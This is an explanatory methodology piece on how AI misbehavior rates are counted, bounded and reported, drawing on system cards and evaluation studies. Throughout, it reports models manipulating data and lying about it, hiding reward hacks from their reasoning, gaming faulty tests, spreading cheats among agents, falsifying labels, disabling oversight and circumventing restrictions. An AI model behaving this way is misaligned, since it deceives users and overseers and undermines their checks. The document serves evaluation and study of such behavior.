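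OpenAI's description of a mental health test in the GPT-6 Astra card is harder to interpret. In this test, a simulated user has a long conversation with the model. OpenAI writes that it checks whether "any assistant response violates policy", which sounds like a rule for whole conversations, but it defines the score as the share of the model's messages that comply. If the model sent 20 messages in each conversation and 99% of its messages across all conversations complied, the share of conversations with no violation could be anywhere from 80% to 99%.

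### Counting the work of agents

Agents' behavior can be counted in more units, because a single task can involve hundreds of tool calls. In OpenAI's simulation of internal coding work, each case was the final turn of a task, meaning everything the agent did after the user's last message. Astra's rate of severe flags per final turn was 0.063%. If each final turn contained 100 tool calls and each flag concerned one of them, the rate per tool call would be about 0.0006%. The rate per coding session could be higher than 0.063%, because a session may contain many turns and the simulation covered only one.

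When agents share their work, even a small number of them can affect most of the results. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents trying to prove mathematical conjectures. One agent discovered that it could redefine the symbols in a theorem, making an unproven statement trivially true without changing its text. The platform automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library, where other agents found the trick. The group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

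Across all agents, the cheating rate was 14%, but if all 34 solutions relied on cheating, the rate for those problems was 100%. A researcher studying how agents behave might prefer the 14% figure, while a mathematician deciding whether to trust the proofs would need the 100% one.

### Rates that cover only some runs

Some rates have a denominator that is itself a result. For example, an evaluator may first count the runs in which a model misbehaved, and then report how often it lied about the misbehavior in those runs. This is a conditional rate, so it doesn't cover runs in which the model didn't misbehave.

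OpenAI's o1 card describes a test in which Apollo Research gave o1 a simple data-processing task and a goal that conflicted with the user's. In 19% of runs, o1 appeared to do the task as requested but subtly changed the data to advance its own goal. When Apollo questioned o1 about what it had done, the model denied the manipulation or invented a false explanation 99% of the time, a figure that covers only the runs in which it had manipulated the data.

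Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all runs in which a model manipulated the data and then lied about it, assuming Apollo questioned the model after every manipulation. The last column covers runs in which Apollo gave o1 a goal but didn't tell it to pursue the goal strongly.

| Apollo's data-processing test | o1-preview | o1 | o1, no strong push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulated data, share of all runs | 26% | 19% | 6% |
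| Lied when questioned, share of runs with manipulation | 71% | 99% | 95% |
| Did both, share of all runs | 18.5% | 18.8% | 5.7% |

o1 looks better than o1-preview in the first row and considerably worse in the second. In the third row, the two models are practically the same. Someone who reported only one of the first two rows could make either model look better with accurate numbers.

Conditional rates can also have very small denominators. Without a strong push toward its goal, o1 tried to disable its oversight in about 1% of runs, and it lied about this 80% of the time. OpenAI doesn't give the number of runs. If Apollo had run this test 500 times, the 80% would come from about five runs, and one more lie would have made it 100%. In another test, o1 never tried to copy itself to another location without the strong push, so the card correctly has a dash instead of a follow-up rate. A rate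 of 0% would suggest that o1 had been questioned and had answered honestly.

The same card applies a similar condition when comparing the safety of o1 and GPT-4o. Outside testers talked to both models at once, without knowing which was which, and rated which one was less safe. OpenAI counted only conversations in which a tester considered at least one response unsafe. Testers rated o1 safer in about 60% of these conversations and GPT-4o safer in 28%, with ties in the remaining 12%. If one in ten of all conversations met the condition and the rest were ties, o1 would have been rated safer in 6% of all conversations, GPT-4o in 2.8%, and neither in about 91%.

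When a rate counts only runs that meet a condition, it can also cover different shares of two models' runs. OpenAI measured "oversight gaming", in which a model's reasoning about how it will be graded or monitored seems to shape its behavior in a way that undermines the test. OpenAI reports this only for runs in which the model behaved well. In the honeypot test, Astra behaved well in all of its runs, but GPT-5.6 Sol did so in at most 45%, because it attacked the honeypot in the rest. If both models had a reported rate of 10%, well-behaved runs with oversight gaming would make up 10% of all Astra's runs and at most 4.5% of all Sol's.

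Counting only the runs that meet a condition changes a rate little when nearly every run meets it. In OpenAI's message-board test, both models found the board in at least 97.5% of runs. If Sol's 52% rate of following the board's instructions counts only the runs in which it found the board, its rate across all runs is still at least 50.7%.

### Unmentioned reward hacks in Google's training run

Google reported that the share of reward hacks a model left out of its written reasoning more than tripled during a training run, but the number of such hacks may have grown by much more or much less. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small, was not part of any production model, and put pressure on the model's written reasoning. The share rose from 11.2% at the beginning of the run to 36.4% at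 the end.

The 36.4% is a share of the model's reward hacks, not of all its tasks. To find out how much silent cheating increased, readers also need to know how the total number of hacks changed. Google gives indirect evidence on this, reporting that hacking-related words became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common.

Suppose first that the 61% is the decline in openly discussed hacks. Of every 100 hacks at the start, 88.8 were open and 11.2 were silent. The open hacks would fall to 34.6. Since open hacks make up 63.6% of the total at the end, that total would be about 54.5, including 19.8 silent hacks. Silent hacks would have risen by 77%, although the total fell by almost half.

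If the total instead rose by 26%, in line with the features of the solutions, there would be 126 hacks at the end, and 36.4% of them, or 45.9, would be silent.

| For every 100 hacks at the start | Start | End, if open hacks fell 61% | End, if all hacks rose 26% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hacks | 100 | 54.5 | 126 |
| Openly discussed | 88.8 | 34.6 | 80.1 |
| Silent | 11.2 | 19.8 | 45.9 |

The second calculation fits Google's wording better, because the 61% refers to words and a model can use fewer words and still mention a hack. On this reading, silent hacks roughly quadrupled and open ones fell by only about 10%. This reading is uncertain because the solution features are an indirect sign of hacking and may not have increased at the same rate as the hacks. Both calculations show more silent hacking, but they give opposite results for whether the model cheated more or less overall. Google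 could settle this by publishing the number of hacks and tasks at each stage.

### Cheating after seeing a teammate cheat

A condition can also describe what a model saw before it acted. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports cheating rates of up to 94% for AI agents. The 94% figure covers agents that rarely cheated alone and had then seen a teammate's cheat accepted.

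The agents worked on programming problems that each had one faulty test. They could submit correct code that failed the test, report the fault, or break the rules by writing code to pass the faulty test. When agents based on GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI model, worked alone, 7% broke the rules. In teams of 4 or 16, 133 of 408 agents (33%) did so in the first round, before there was any record of their teammates' work.

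The difference came from one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When single agents received the same sentence, 30 of 68 (44%) cheated. The 33% is therefore a rate for agents given that instruction, not evidence that they copied one another.

To estimate how often agents would cheat in a real project, someone would need to know how many see an accepted cheat. If one agent in ten did, and the others cheated at the 7% rate for agents working alone, the overall rate would be

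0.1 × 94% + 0.9 × 7% ≈ 15.7%

If half of the agents saw one, the rate would be about 50%. The proportion could also change during a project, because each accepted cheat gives other agents something to copy.

### Traffic that OpenAI left out

Evaluators also change the denominator when they exclude cases before the judge sees them. Williams and colleagues list the ChatGPT traffic they excluded from their deployment simulation and acknowledge that their rates best represent the remaining traffic. They don't say how much traffic they excluded or how often models misbehaved in it.

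Each exclusion could have pushed the rate in either direction. The reasons in the table are plausible guesses, not measurements.

| Left out | Why including it might raise the rate | Why including it might lower the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models | They may discuss more sensitive subjects | They may mostly use ChatGPT for routine work |
| Temporary chats | People may use them for requests they don't want in their history | Many may be short, simple questions |
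| OpenAI employees | Staff may deliberately look for weaknesses | Staff may write clearer instructions |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | Long professional tasks give a model more work to misreport | Employees may make fewer abusive or sexual requests |
| API, through which developers build their own products | Developers may leave out ChatGPT's standard instructions | Many requests may be narrow jobs, such as sorting text |
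| Codex | A coding agent can falsely claim that its code works | Coding requests rarely call for disallowed content |
| Conversations with file attachments | The model may invent the contents of a file it couldn't read | A file may supply facts that the model would otherwise invent |

Adding Enterprise traffic could plausibly lower the rate of harassment but raise the rate of misrepresented work, so a single correction for all 20 behaviors would make little sense.

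The effect of excluding responses depends on how many are excluded and how common misbehavior is among them. For GPT-5.4, the harassment rate in the kept traffic was 63.4 per 100,000 responses. If OpenAI had excluded 30% of all responses, the overall rate would be about 101 per 100,000 if harassment was three times as common in the excluded responses as in the kept ones, and about 51 if it was a third as common.

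The researchers applied the same exclusions to the forecasts and the real rates, so comparing the two can't reveal this kind of error. A forecast could match the measured rate exactly and still be far from the rate for everyone who uses the model. The comparison is a fair test of whether the simulation predicts behavior in the traffic they kept, but the result may not apply to a company that uses the model through the API.

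The researchers also started measuring GPT-5.4 seven days after its release and stopped after 21 days. This leaves out the first week, when curious users may be more likely to test a new model's limits. But users may need more than a week to find its weak points and share them. OpenAI could check the first possibility by running the same judge on the missing week.

### Tasks that OpenAI couldn't rebuild

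The simulation of internal coding work included only tasks with recoverable files and at least one tool call, 54,218 in total. Both requirements could have affected the number of severe flags, which was 34 for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Requiring a tool call probably raised the severe rates. An agent that only answers a question can mislead the user, but it can't delete data or upload a password. Suppose OpenAI had left out another 54,218 tasks without tool calls and neither model would have had a severe flag in any of them. Including those tasks would have halved both models' rates, with Astra's falling from 0.063% to 0.031%, and left the 53% reduction unchanged.

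The effect of requiring recoverable files is less clear. Tasks that depend on live databases or other outside services may be harder to rebuild, and mistakes in them may do more damage. If so, leaving them out lowered the rates of severe misbehavior. But OpenAI may also have left out many small experiments because their files had been deleted. Those were probably less risky, so leaving them out would have raised the rates.

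This exclusion could also have affected the comparison between Astra and Sol. Astra had fewer flags overall, but more flags for searching for passwords and other credentials. If the missing tasks gave agents more reason to look for credentials, Astra's advantage might have been smaller on those tasks.

To check for the effect of test awareness, OpenAI excluded every task in which either model voiced it, and the reduction in severe flags grew from 53% to about 57%. Astra had voiced awareness in 9.6% of tasks and Sol in 2.8%, so OpenAI must have excluded between 9.6% and 12.4% of the tasks, or roughly 5,200 to 6,700.

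A few flags could account for the change. Astra had 34 flags and Sol had 73, so the original reduction is 1 − 34/73, or 53.4%. If the dropped tasks contained three of Astra's flags and one of Sol's, the new reduction would be 1 − 31/72, or 56.9%. The check therefore shows that Astra's advantage doesn't depend on the dropped tasks, but it gives little reason to think that the true advantage is larger than 53%.

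OpenAI was right to drop the same tasks for both models. If it had dropped only each model's own test-aware runs, Astra would have lost over three times as many tasks as Sol, and the two rates would have been based on different sets of tasks.

### Runs that crash, stop early or end in a refusal

Some runs produce no result that the judge can label because a server fails, the agent reaches its time or length limit, or the model refuses to start. An evaluator can leave these runs out, count them as harmless, or count them as failures.

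Suppose an evaluator starts 1,000 runs. The judge flags 20 and clears 880, and the other 100 don't finish.

| Treatment of the 100 unfinished runs | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 20 of 900 | 2.2% |
| Counted as harmless | 20 of 1,000 | 2.0% |
| Counted as misbehavior | 120 of 1,000 | 12.0% |

The first row gives the rate assuming that unfinished runs would have contained misbehavior as often as finished ones. The last two rows give the lowest and highest rates possible if all 1,000 runs had finished.

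How an evaluator treats unfinished runs can also change which of two models looks better. Suppose each model is run 1,000 times. The first finishes 500 runs, 20 of which are flagged, and the second finishes all 1,000, 30 of which are flagged. If the evaluator leaves out unfinished runs, the first model's rate is 4% and the second's is 3%. If the evaluator counts them as harmless, the first model's rate drops to 2%, and it looks safer than the second.

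Evaluators can reasonably leave out runs that crashed for reasons unrelated to the model, such as a power failure. But an agent that deletes files it shouldn't touch may crash its own test environment. An evaluator who treats every crash as a technical error would then remove some of the worst runs from the results.

A truncated run may already contain misbehavior, so the judge should read the part that exists. If the judge finds none, the run shows only that the model behaved well up to the cutoff.

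How to count a refusal depends on what is being tested. When a user asks for help with a crime, the model should refuse, so the run belongs in the denominator as a success. When the test is whether an agent cheats on a coding task, a model that refuses to begin has no opportunity to cheat, and counting that run as harmless makes the model look more honest than the evidence supports.

OpenAI's November 2026 study of Astra's work on safety research is a good example of how to report the effect of refusals, because it gives the gap between safety and capabilities tasks both with refusals included (six percentage points) and with them excluded (five).

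Neither the alignment results in the Astra card nor the paper by Williams and colleagues includes a rule for runs that crash or stop early. Judging by the totals, some runs or labels seem to be missing. In the UK AI Security Institute's test of supply-chain attacks, for example, Astra attacked in 60 of 499 runs under one set of instructions and 2 of 500 under another. If the evaluators planned 500 runs for each, the missing run could raise the first rate from 12.0% to 12.2% at most.

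Missing cases matter more in small samples. On one set of reward-hacking tests, Williams and colleagues used three measures of GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested, with results covering 180, 177 and 167 cases. The researchers don't explain the difference, but the judge may have failed to return some labels. If all three measures started with the same 180 cases, the missing labels leave the following ranges.

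| Measure | Published rate | If no missing case showed it | If every missing case did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voiced awareness of an alignment test | 5 of 177 (2.8%) | 2.8% | 4.4% |
| Metagaming | 115 of 167 (68.9%) | 63.9% | 71.1% |

Three missing labels could raise the first rate by more than half because the behavior is rare, while thirteen could change the second by only a few percentage points in either direction.

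Unfinished runs can also hide what a model would do once its tools work properly. When METR tested an early version of o1 in 2024, it estimated that about 70% of the failures it observed were probably spurious, including cases where the model failed to use its tools correctly. METR was measuring ability, so these failures made o1 look less capable than it was. In a misbehavior test, the same failures could make a model look safer by preventing it from misusing its tools.

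## How many samples a small rate needs

Even if an evaluator fixes the prompts, settings, judge and exclusions, rerunning the test will give a somewhat different rate, and the difference can be large when misbehavior is rare. If a model misbehaves in one response out of 1,000 on average, a test of 1,000 responses has a 37% chance of finding no cases and a 26% chance of finding two or more.

### Intervals that work near zero

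A 95% confidence interval shows how far chance could have moved a measured rate. If evaluators repeated a test many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate, meaning the rate that the same judge would report after unlimited runs. The interval therefore doesn't account for the judge's errors.

The simplest formula starts from the observed rate p, which is K cases in n runs:

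p ± 1.96 × √[p(1 − p) / n]

If K is zero, this interval runs from 0% to 0%, as if the test had proved that the behavior never happens. When the true rate is 1%, there is a 37% chance that 100 runs will include no cases of the behavior, so the supposed 95% interval contains the true rate only about 63% of the time.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this formula on simulated results with true rates spread evenly from 0% to 100%. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often. They recommend against using the formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points. For rare behavior, the number of times the behavior occurs matters more than the number of runs, so a test with thousands of runs can have the same problem.

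Bowyer and colleagues recommend either Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The Wilson interval contains every possible true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error calculated from that possible true rate. The interval never extends below zero, and it keeps a sensible width even when the sample contains no cases.

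| Cases | Simplest interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 36 of 100 | 26.6% to 45.4% | 27.3% to 45.8% |
| 17 of 10,000 | 0.09% to 0.25% | 0.11% to 0.27% |
| 1 of 1,000 | −0.10% to 0.30% | 0.02% to 0.56% |
| 0 of 100 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.7% |

Sometimes an evaluator needs a single estimate that isn't zero. Williams and colleagues scored their forecasts with a formula that takes the logarithm of the forecast rate, and zero has no logarithm. So they used the Jeffreys estimate, (K + 1/2) / (N + 1), where K is the number of responses showing the misbehavior and N is the total number of responses. When K is zero, the estimate depends only on N, so every model gets about 0.5% with 100 responses and 0.005% with 10,000.

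### Apollo's falsification counts

The first two rows of the table show results from Apollo Research's AI-welfare labeling test. GPT-6 Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100 (36%).

It is reasonable to run Astra more times than Sol. One hundred runs are enough to show that Sol falsifies labels often, but 100 runs of Astra would have had an 84% chance of producing no cases. Chance can't explain the gap between the models, because the bottom of Sol's interval is about 100 times the top of Astra's.

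Publishing the counts also helps readers catch mistakes. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives Sol's rate as 0.36%. That figure would make Astra's rate about half of Sol's, but the actual ratio is about 1 to 200.

The narrow interval around Astra's 0.17% accounts only for chance. Apollo treats its low rates as weak evidence because of Astra's test awareness and the short testing period. More runs wouldn't solve the problem of test awareness. If a model behaves well because it recognizes a test, a million runs would measure its behavior in tests precisely but provide little evidence about its behavior elsewhere. Apollo used six test environments, but OpenAI gives falsification counts for only one.

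### What a count of zero rules out

The probability of seeing no cases in n independent runs, (1 − p)^n, falls to 5% when the true rate p is about 3/n. This gives the rule of three: after zero cases in n runs, rates up to about 3/n remain plausible at 95% confidence. (The Wilson limit is a little higher because it leaves 2.5% on each side instead of 5% on one.)

Astra falsified nothing in the 20,000 runs where Apollo's prompts explained the harm of inaccurate labels, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.015% for its falsification rate in those runs. The interval for the ordinary runs starts at 0.11%, about seven times as high, so the explanation almost certainly reduced falsification.

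The rule is harder to apply to OpenAI's most prominent zero. Astra never attacked the planted target in the honeypot test, but the text of the system card doesn't give the number of runs. OpenAI does report that Astra arguably tried to contact other agents in 0.2% of cases in the same test. That implies at least 400 runs, because even one case in fewer runs would round to more than 0.2%. The upper limit on the true attack rate would be 0.75% with exactly 400 independent runs and 0.06% with 5,000.

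Two other zeros in the card, from the workplace tests without the confirmation policy, show why the number matters:

- Security weakening fell from 8.1% for Sol to 0.0% for Astra. Even with only 100 independent tasks, a model with Sol's rate would have had about a 1 in 5,000 chance of scoring zero.
- Circumventing restrictions fell from 0.4% to 0.0%. If each model did 500 tasks, Sol's rate comes from two cases, and a model no better than Sol would have had a 13% chance of scoring zero.

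The first result is strong evidence of improvement and the second is weak, yet they look the same in Astra's column.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how well zero failures on a test the size of AdvBench (520 prompts) can distinguish a model from one that misbehaves half as often. If the two possible rates are 1% and 0.5%, zero failures are about 14 times as likely under the lower rate, which is strong evidence for it. Even a single failure would favor the lower rate, since a 1% rate would produce about five on average. If the possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, zero failures are only 1.3 times as likely under the lower rate.

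For very rare behavior, a test with no failures is almost useless at any practical sample size. When the higher rate is below about 0.0014%, zero failures in 100,000 independent prompts favor the lower rate by less than a factor of two. Kaur argues that in such cases evaluators should look for other kinds of evidence instead of building larger benchmarks. One option is more skilled testing, if it succeeds much more often against unsafe models than against safe ones.

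### The detection threshold for new behaviors

Finding a behavior that nobody has listed yet requires more than one case, because an auditor may not recognize a single odd response as part of a pattern. Williams and colleagues set a threshold before looking at GPT-5.4's real traffic. They assumed their audit would find any new type of misbehavior that appeared at least ten times in the sample. They allowed for up to ten new types, with at most a 5% chance of missing any type above the threshold, or 0.5% for each.

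With about 700,000 sampled responses, the threshold is 0.00286%, or roughly one response in 35,000. A behavior at that rate would appear 20 times on average, with about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. At half that rate, it would appear ten times on average, and the audit could miss it almost half the time.

The audit found no new type of misbehavior in GPT-5.4's traffic. If the audit catches every type of misbehavior that appears at least ten times, this supports the claim that no new type was more common than about 0.003%.

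### Choosing the number of runs in advance

Evaluators can estimate how many runs they need before starting. The table gives the number for three common aims, assuming the runs are independent. The third column is the number of runs needed for the simple interval to extend about half the rate in each direction, which takes about 15 cases. The last column is the number needed for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference when a new model's true rate is half the old one's and each model is tested on separate prompts.

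| Rate of interest | Runs without a case to rule it out | Runs to estimate it within about 50% | Runs per model to detect a halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 1,500 | 4,700 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 15,000 | 47,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 150,000 | 470,000 |
| 0.001% | 300,000 | 1.5 million | 4.7 million |

Detecting that a rate has halved takes about 16 times as many runs as ruling that rate out. OpenAI's coding simulation, with 54,218 tasks and a rate of 0.135% for Sol, was large enough to detect a halving. A test of 1,000 tasks would probably have produced one or two flags for Sol and one or none for Astra.

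A result that isn't statistically significant can therefore mean that nothing changed or that the test was too small. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI reports that the faster version of the model did worse than GPT-4o in five categories of disallowed content. It describes two of the declines as statistically significant and attributes the other three to "natural noise in the evaluation". This explanation may be right, but readers need the number of prompts to judge whether the test was large enough to detect a real decline.

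NAAIMES, an international network of government bodies that work on AI evaluation, recommends this kind of planning in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guidance advises evaluators to consider statistical power (the chance that a test detects a real difference) when they choose a benchmark and decide how many trials to run. But it mainly covers tests of ability. It excludes the interpretation of results and tests of how likely models are to behave in certain ways, which would include most misbehavior tests.

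### Many samples of few prompts

The table's numbers are too low when an evaluator samples the same prompts repeatedly. A prompt that has produced misbehavior once is more likely than other prompts to do so again, so the runs aren't independent. Ten thousand responses to 100 prompts can give a precise rate for those prompts but a poor estimate for prompts in general.

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) make this distinction for tests of ability in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report published by the US standards agency NIST. They separate "benchmark accuracy", a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", its performance on all similar questions. Generalized accuracy needs a wider interval because another set of questions could have been easier or harder. According to NIST's summary, some pairs of models differ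 significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Keller and colleagues ask evaluators to specify which accuracy they are estimating, and the same advice makes sense for misbehavior rates.

The design effect measures how much information repeated sampling loses. With m responses per prompt, it is

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here ρ is the share of total variance that comes from differences between prompts. It is 0 if every prompt has the same probability of misbehavior, and 1 if each prompt either always or never produces it. The effective sample size is the number of responses divided by the design effect. As *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the interval widens by a factor of roughly the square root of the design effect.

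In the earlier example where 2% of prompts fail 10% of the time and the rest never do, ρ is about 0.1. Suppose an evaluator samples 50 responses to each of 200 prompts from that set and finds 20 failures. The design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.1, or 5.9, so the 10,000 responses give about as much information as 1,700 independent ones. The Wilson interval widens from 0.13%–0.31% to about 0.07%–0.55%.

Sampling each prompt 500 times instead of 50 would raise the effective sample size only to about 1,960, and no number of repeats could raise it above 2,000. Using 2,000 prompts with 50 responses each would require the same number of responses and raise it to about 17,000. When the aim is to estimate a rate for prompts in general, adding new prompts is usually better than repeating existing ones.

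Researchers have measured much larger values of ρ than 0.1:

- *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when AI models name individual people in their answers, collected 2,400 responses, with 20 per prompt. With ρ at 0.258, they were worth about 407 independent responses.
- *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had AI models rate the same items ten times each. On one benchmark, ρ was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten ratings carried as much information as one or two independent ones.

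The second result applies to judges. Asking the same judge ten times about one response mostly repeats its first opinion.

OpenAI's GPT-5 card acknowledges this problem for its tests of dangerous capabilities. OpenAI calculated the confidence intervals by resampling the model's attempts at each problem, which captures the randomness between attempts but not all of the variation between problems. The card warns that these intervals can be too narrow, especially when a success rate is near 0% or 100% and there are few attempts. For example, if the model fails every attempt at every problem, every resample also contains only failures, and the interval has zero width.

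Prompts can also resemble one another because they share a template, author or scenario. Standard statistical corrections can treat each such source as a group, but *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) points out that these corrections underestimate uncertainty when there are few groups. Many benchmarks draw on only two to ten sources. If all the prompts come from one source, the data can't show how much the rate would vary between sources. For the same reason, Apollo's 10,000 runs of the labeling task can't show how often Astra would falsify data in other kinds of research.

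### Comparing two models on the same prompts

A difference between prompt sets can look like a difference between models. In the example above, a random set of 200 prompts contains four risky ones on average, but sets with two or six are common. The same model would have a misbehavior rate of about 0.1% on a set with two risky prompts and 0.3% on a set with six. Testing both models on the same set avoids this problem.

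It also makes the comparison more precise. The variance of the difference between two rates is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

When the same prompts tend to be difficult for both models, the covariance is positive and the variance of the difference between their rates shrinks. *Who Gets Named* did not apply the design effect when comparing models on shared prompts, because it would have widened intervals that should have narrowed. The study instead shuffled the outcomes within each prompt 20,000 times to see how often chance alone would produce differences at least as large as those observed.

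With yes-or-no labels, only the prompts on which exactly one model misbehaves help tell two models apart. In OpenAI's coding simulation, if Astra's 34 severe flags and Sol's 73 all fell on different tasks, two equally safe models should have split those 107 tasks about evenly. The chance of a split as uneven as 73 to 34 is well under 1 in 1,000. If the models shared 20 flagged tasks, the split would be 53 to 14, which is even less likely by chance. OpenAI doesn't report the overlap, but in either case the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

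### Subgroups and headline results

Each additional comparison adds a chance of a false finding. If an evaluator runs independent tests on 20 behaviors that haven't changed, each at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one "significant" change is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A simple remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of comparisons, as Williams and colleagues did when they allowed for ten new types of misbehavior.

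Picking the largest change also exaggerates its size. Suppose each of the 20 behaviors produces ten cases on average for both the old model and the new one. The count for the behavior that appears to improve most would typically fall by about half, even though its underlying rate had not changed.

A breakdown is more trustworthy when it includes every subgroup. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI divided its impossible coding tasks by type of obstacle and found less deception than with o3 for 10 of 11 types. If the models were equally deceptive and the types independent, GPT-5 would appear less deceptive on at least 10 types only about 0.6% of the time. Readers could not make this calculation if an evaluator reported only the most favorable type.

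On the first page of their paper, Williams and colleagues highlight that their simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 out of 13 large changes. That figure leaves out 14 smaller changes. For those, the simulation gave the right direction 8 times, which is close to chance, and the challenging prompts gave it 9 times.

Companies also choose which test to put in an announcement. OpenAI's launch page illustrated Astra's judgment with the honeypot test, in which the rate fell from 48% to zero. The system card includes another test of whether models respect restrictions, using warnings such as "access denied" errors in low-stakes work. Astra tried to get around them in 19% of runs and Sol in 64%. Both tests show a large improvement, but a reader who saw only the honeypot result might think the problem had disappeared.

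A model can also have a low failure rate because researchers searched less successfully for its failures. Anthropic cautions that differences between models in its audits may arise partly because the researchers didn't find the version of a setup most likely to make each model fail.

Registering the analysis in advance limits the choices evaluators can make after seeing the results. Williams and colleagues registered their hypotheses and scoring rules before GPT-5.4's release, then published the results for all three versions of their forecasts. The p-values below come from tests of whether the simulation beat each alternative.

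| Version | Against no change | Against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March, before the release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| April, after improvements to the simulation | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, after corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The April version looks best in both columns, but it contained two errors. One was the error in converting the challenging-prompt scores. The other was a copying mistake that gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change forecast look worse than it was. Correcting both weakened the researchers' own results.

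## What must be recorded to recompute a rate

Someone who doubts a published misbehavior rate can redo the division, judge the same transcripts again, rerun the model on the same prompts, or repeat the study on new prompts. Each check needs different records and finds different mistakes.

### Four kinds of checking

| Check | Records it needs | Mistakes it can find |
|---|---|---|
| Redoing the division | Both counts, the unit of count, the exclusions | Wrong arithmetic, mismatched units, missing cases |
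| Rejudging | The transcripts, the judge model, its instructions, the cut-off | False flags, missed cases, a questionable definition |
| Resampling | The prompts, the settings, the model snapshot, the agent software, the judge | A lucky or unlucky run, wrong settings, the wrong model version |
| Repeating the study on fresh prompts | How the evaluator drew the prompts, and everything resampling needs except the prompts themselves | A prompt set that doesn't represent its source |

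Redoing the division should give exactly the published number. Any difference suggests a mistake or an unreported step. This check revealed the small discrepancy in o1's deception rate.

Rejudging can change a result even when the arithmetic is correct. In OpenAI's tests of its dots agents, the judge flagged one run as an attempt to get around the automatic reviewer and another as an attack on the honeypot. Staff read both runs and decided that the judge was wrong. Someone who had only the flags would have reported two rates above zero.

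Resampling rarely gives exactly the same number, so the checker has to know how much difference to expect. If OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra again on the same 54,218 coding tasks with nothing changed, it could plausibly get 18 to 50 severe flags instead of 34. The standard deviation is up to √34 for each count and up to √68, or about 8, for the difference between two counts. The range would be narrower if a few tasks produced a flag every time.

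Resampling can also expose a wrong setting. On September 22, OpenAI revised Astra's scores on a health benchmark because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. The card's change log doesn't include the old scores or a description of the misconfiguration, so readers can't tell how much it affected the results.

Fresh prompts add another source of variation, because the new set may be easier or harder than the old one. A report therefore needs to specify which check it performed. OpenAI later compared GPT-5.6 Sol with the smaller GPT-6 Sol on 50,319 coding tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol received 66 severe flags, or 0.131%. That is very close to its earlier 0.135%, but there are three possible explanations:

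- OpenAI drew new tasks, and the result held up on fresh prompts.
- OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol again on some of the original 54,218 tasks, and the result held up on resampling.
- OpenAI reused the old outputs for a subset of the original tasks, in which case the two rates share most of their data and had to be similar.

The card doesn't specify which is correct. The first would be good evidence that the rate is stable, but the third would be almost no evidence of that.

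### An example record

The record below is invented. It describes an evaluation of how often a coding agent tells its user that the tests passed when they failed or never ran.

| Check | Item | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Division | Counts | 18 confirmed cases in 4,000 runs: 0.45% (95% interval 0.28% to 0.71%) |
| Division | Unit | One run, from the user's request to the agent's final message |
| Division | Exclusions | 120 of 4,120 runs, because the server failed before the agent's first action |
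| Division | Unfinished runs | 65 runs hit the turn limit; the judge read what existed, and they stay in the 4,000 |
| Division | Attempts | One per task |
| Rejudging | Transcripts | All 4,000, with reasoning and tool calls, available to vetted researchers |
| Rejudging | Judge | Model J, snapshot of September 2, 2026, high reasoning effort; reads reasoning, actions and final message |
| Rejudging | Instructions | Version 4, full text in the appendix |
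| Rejudging | Cut-off | A score of 3 or more out of 4 |
| Rejudging | Human check | People read all 22 flags and confirmed 18; they also read 400 random unflagged runs and found no missed cases |
| Resampling | Prompts | 200 of the 4,120 tasks are public; the rest are private, with a public hash of the full file |
| Resampling | Model | Model M, snapshot of October 14, 2026, through the developer's API, with no fallback model |
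| Resampling | Settings | High reasoning effort, default temperature and top-p, at most 200 turns |
| Resampling | Agent software | Version 1.8 of an open-source package, with the system prompt and configuration file |
| Resampling | Dates of the runs | November 3 to 6, 2026 |
| Fresh prompts | Source | Coding requests from consenting users in September 2026 |
| Fresh prompts | Eligibility | Projects with working tests; 61,300 requests qualified |
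| Fresh prompts | Selection | Random draw; nobody replaced or reworded a task afterwards |
| Fresh prompts | Analysis plan | Public since October 20, 2026; no later changes |

A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing even one character of the file changes the code. If the evaluator later shows the private tasks to an auditor, the auditor can recalculate the hash and confirm that the original test used the same tasks.

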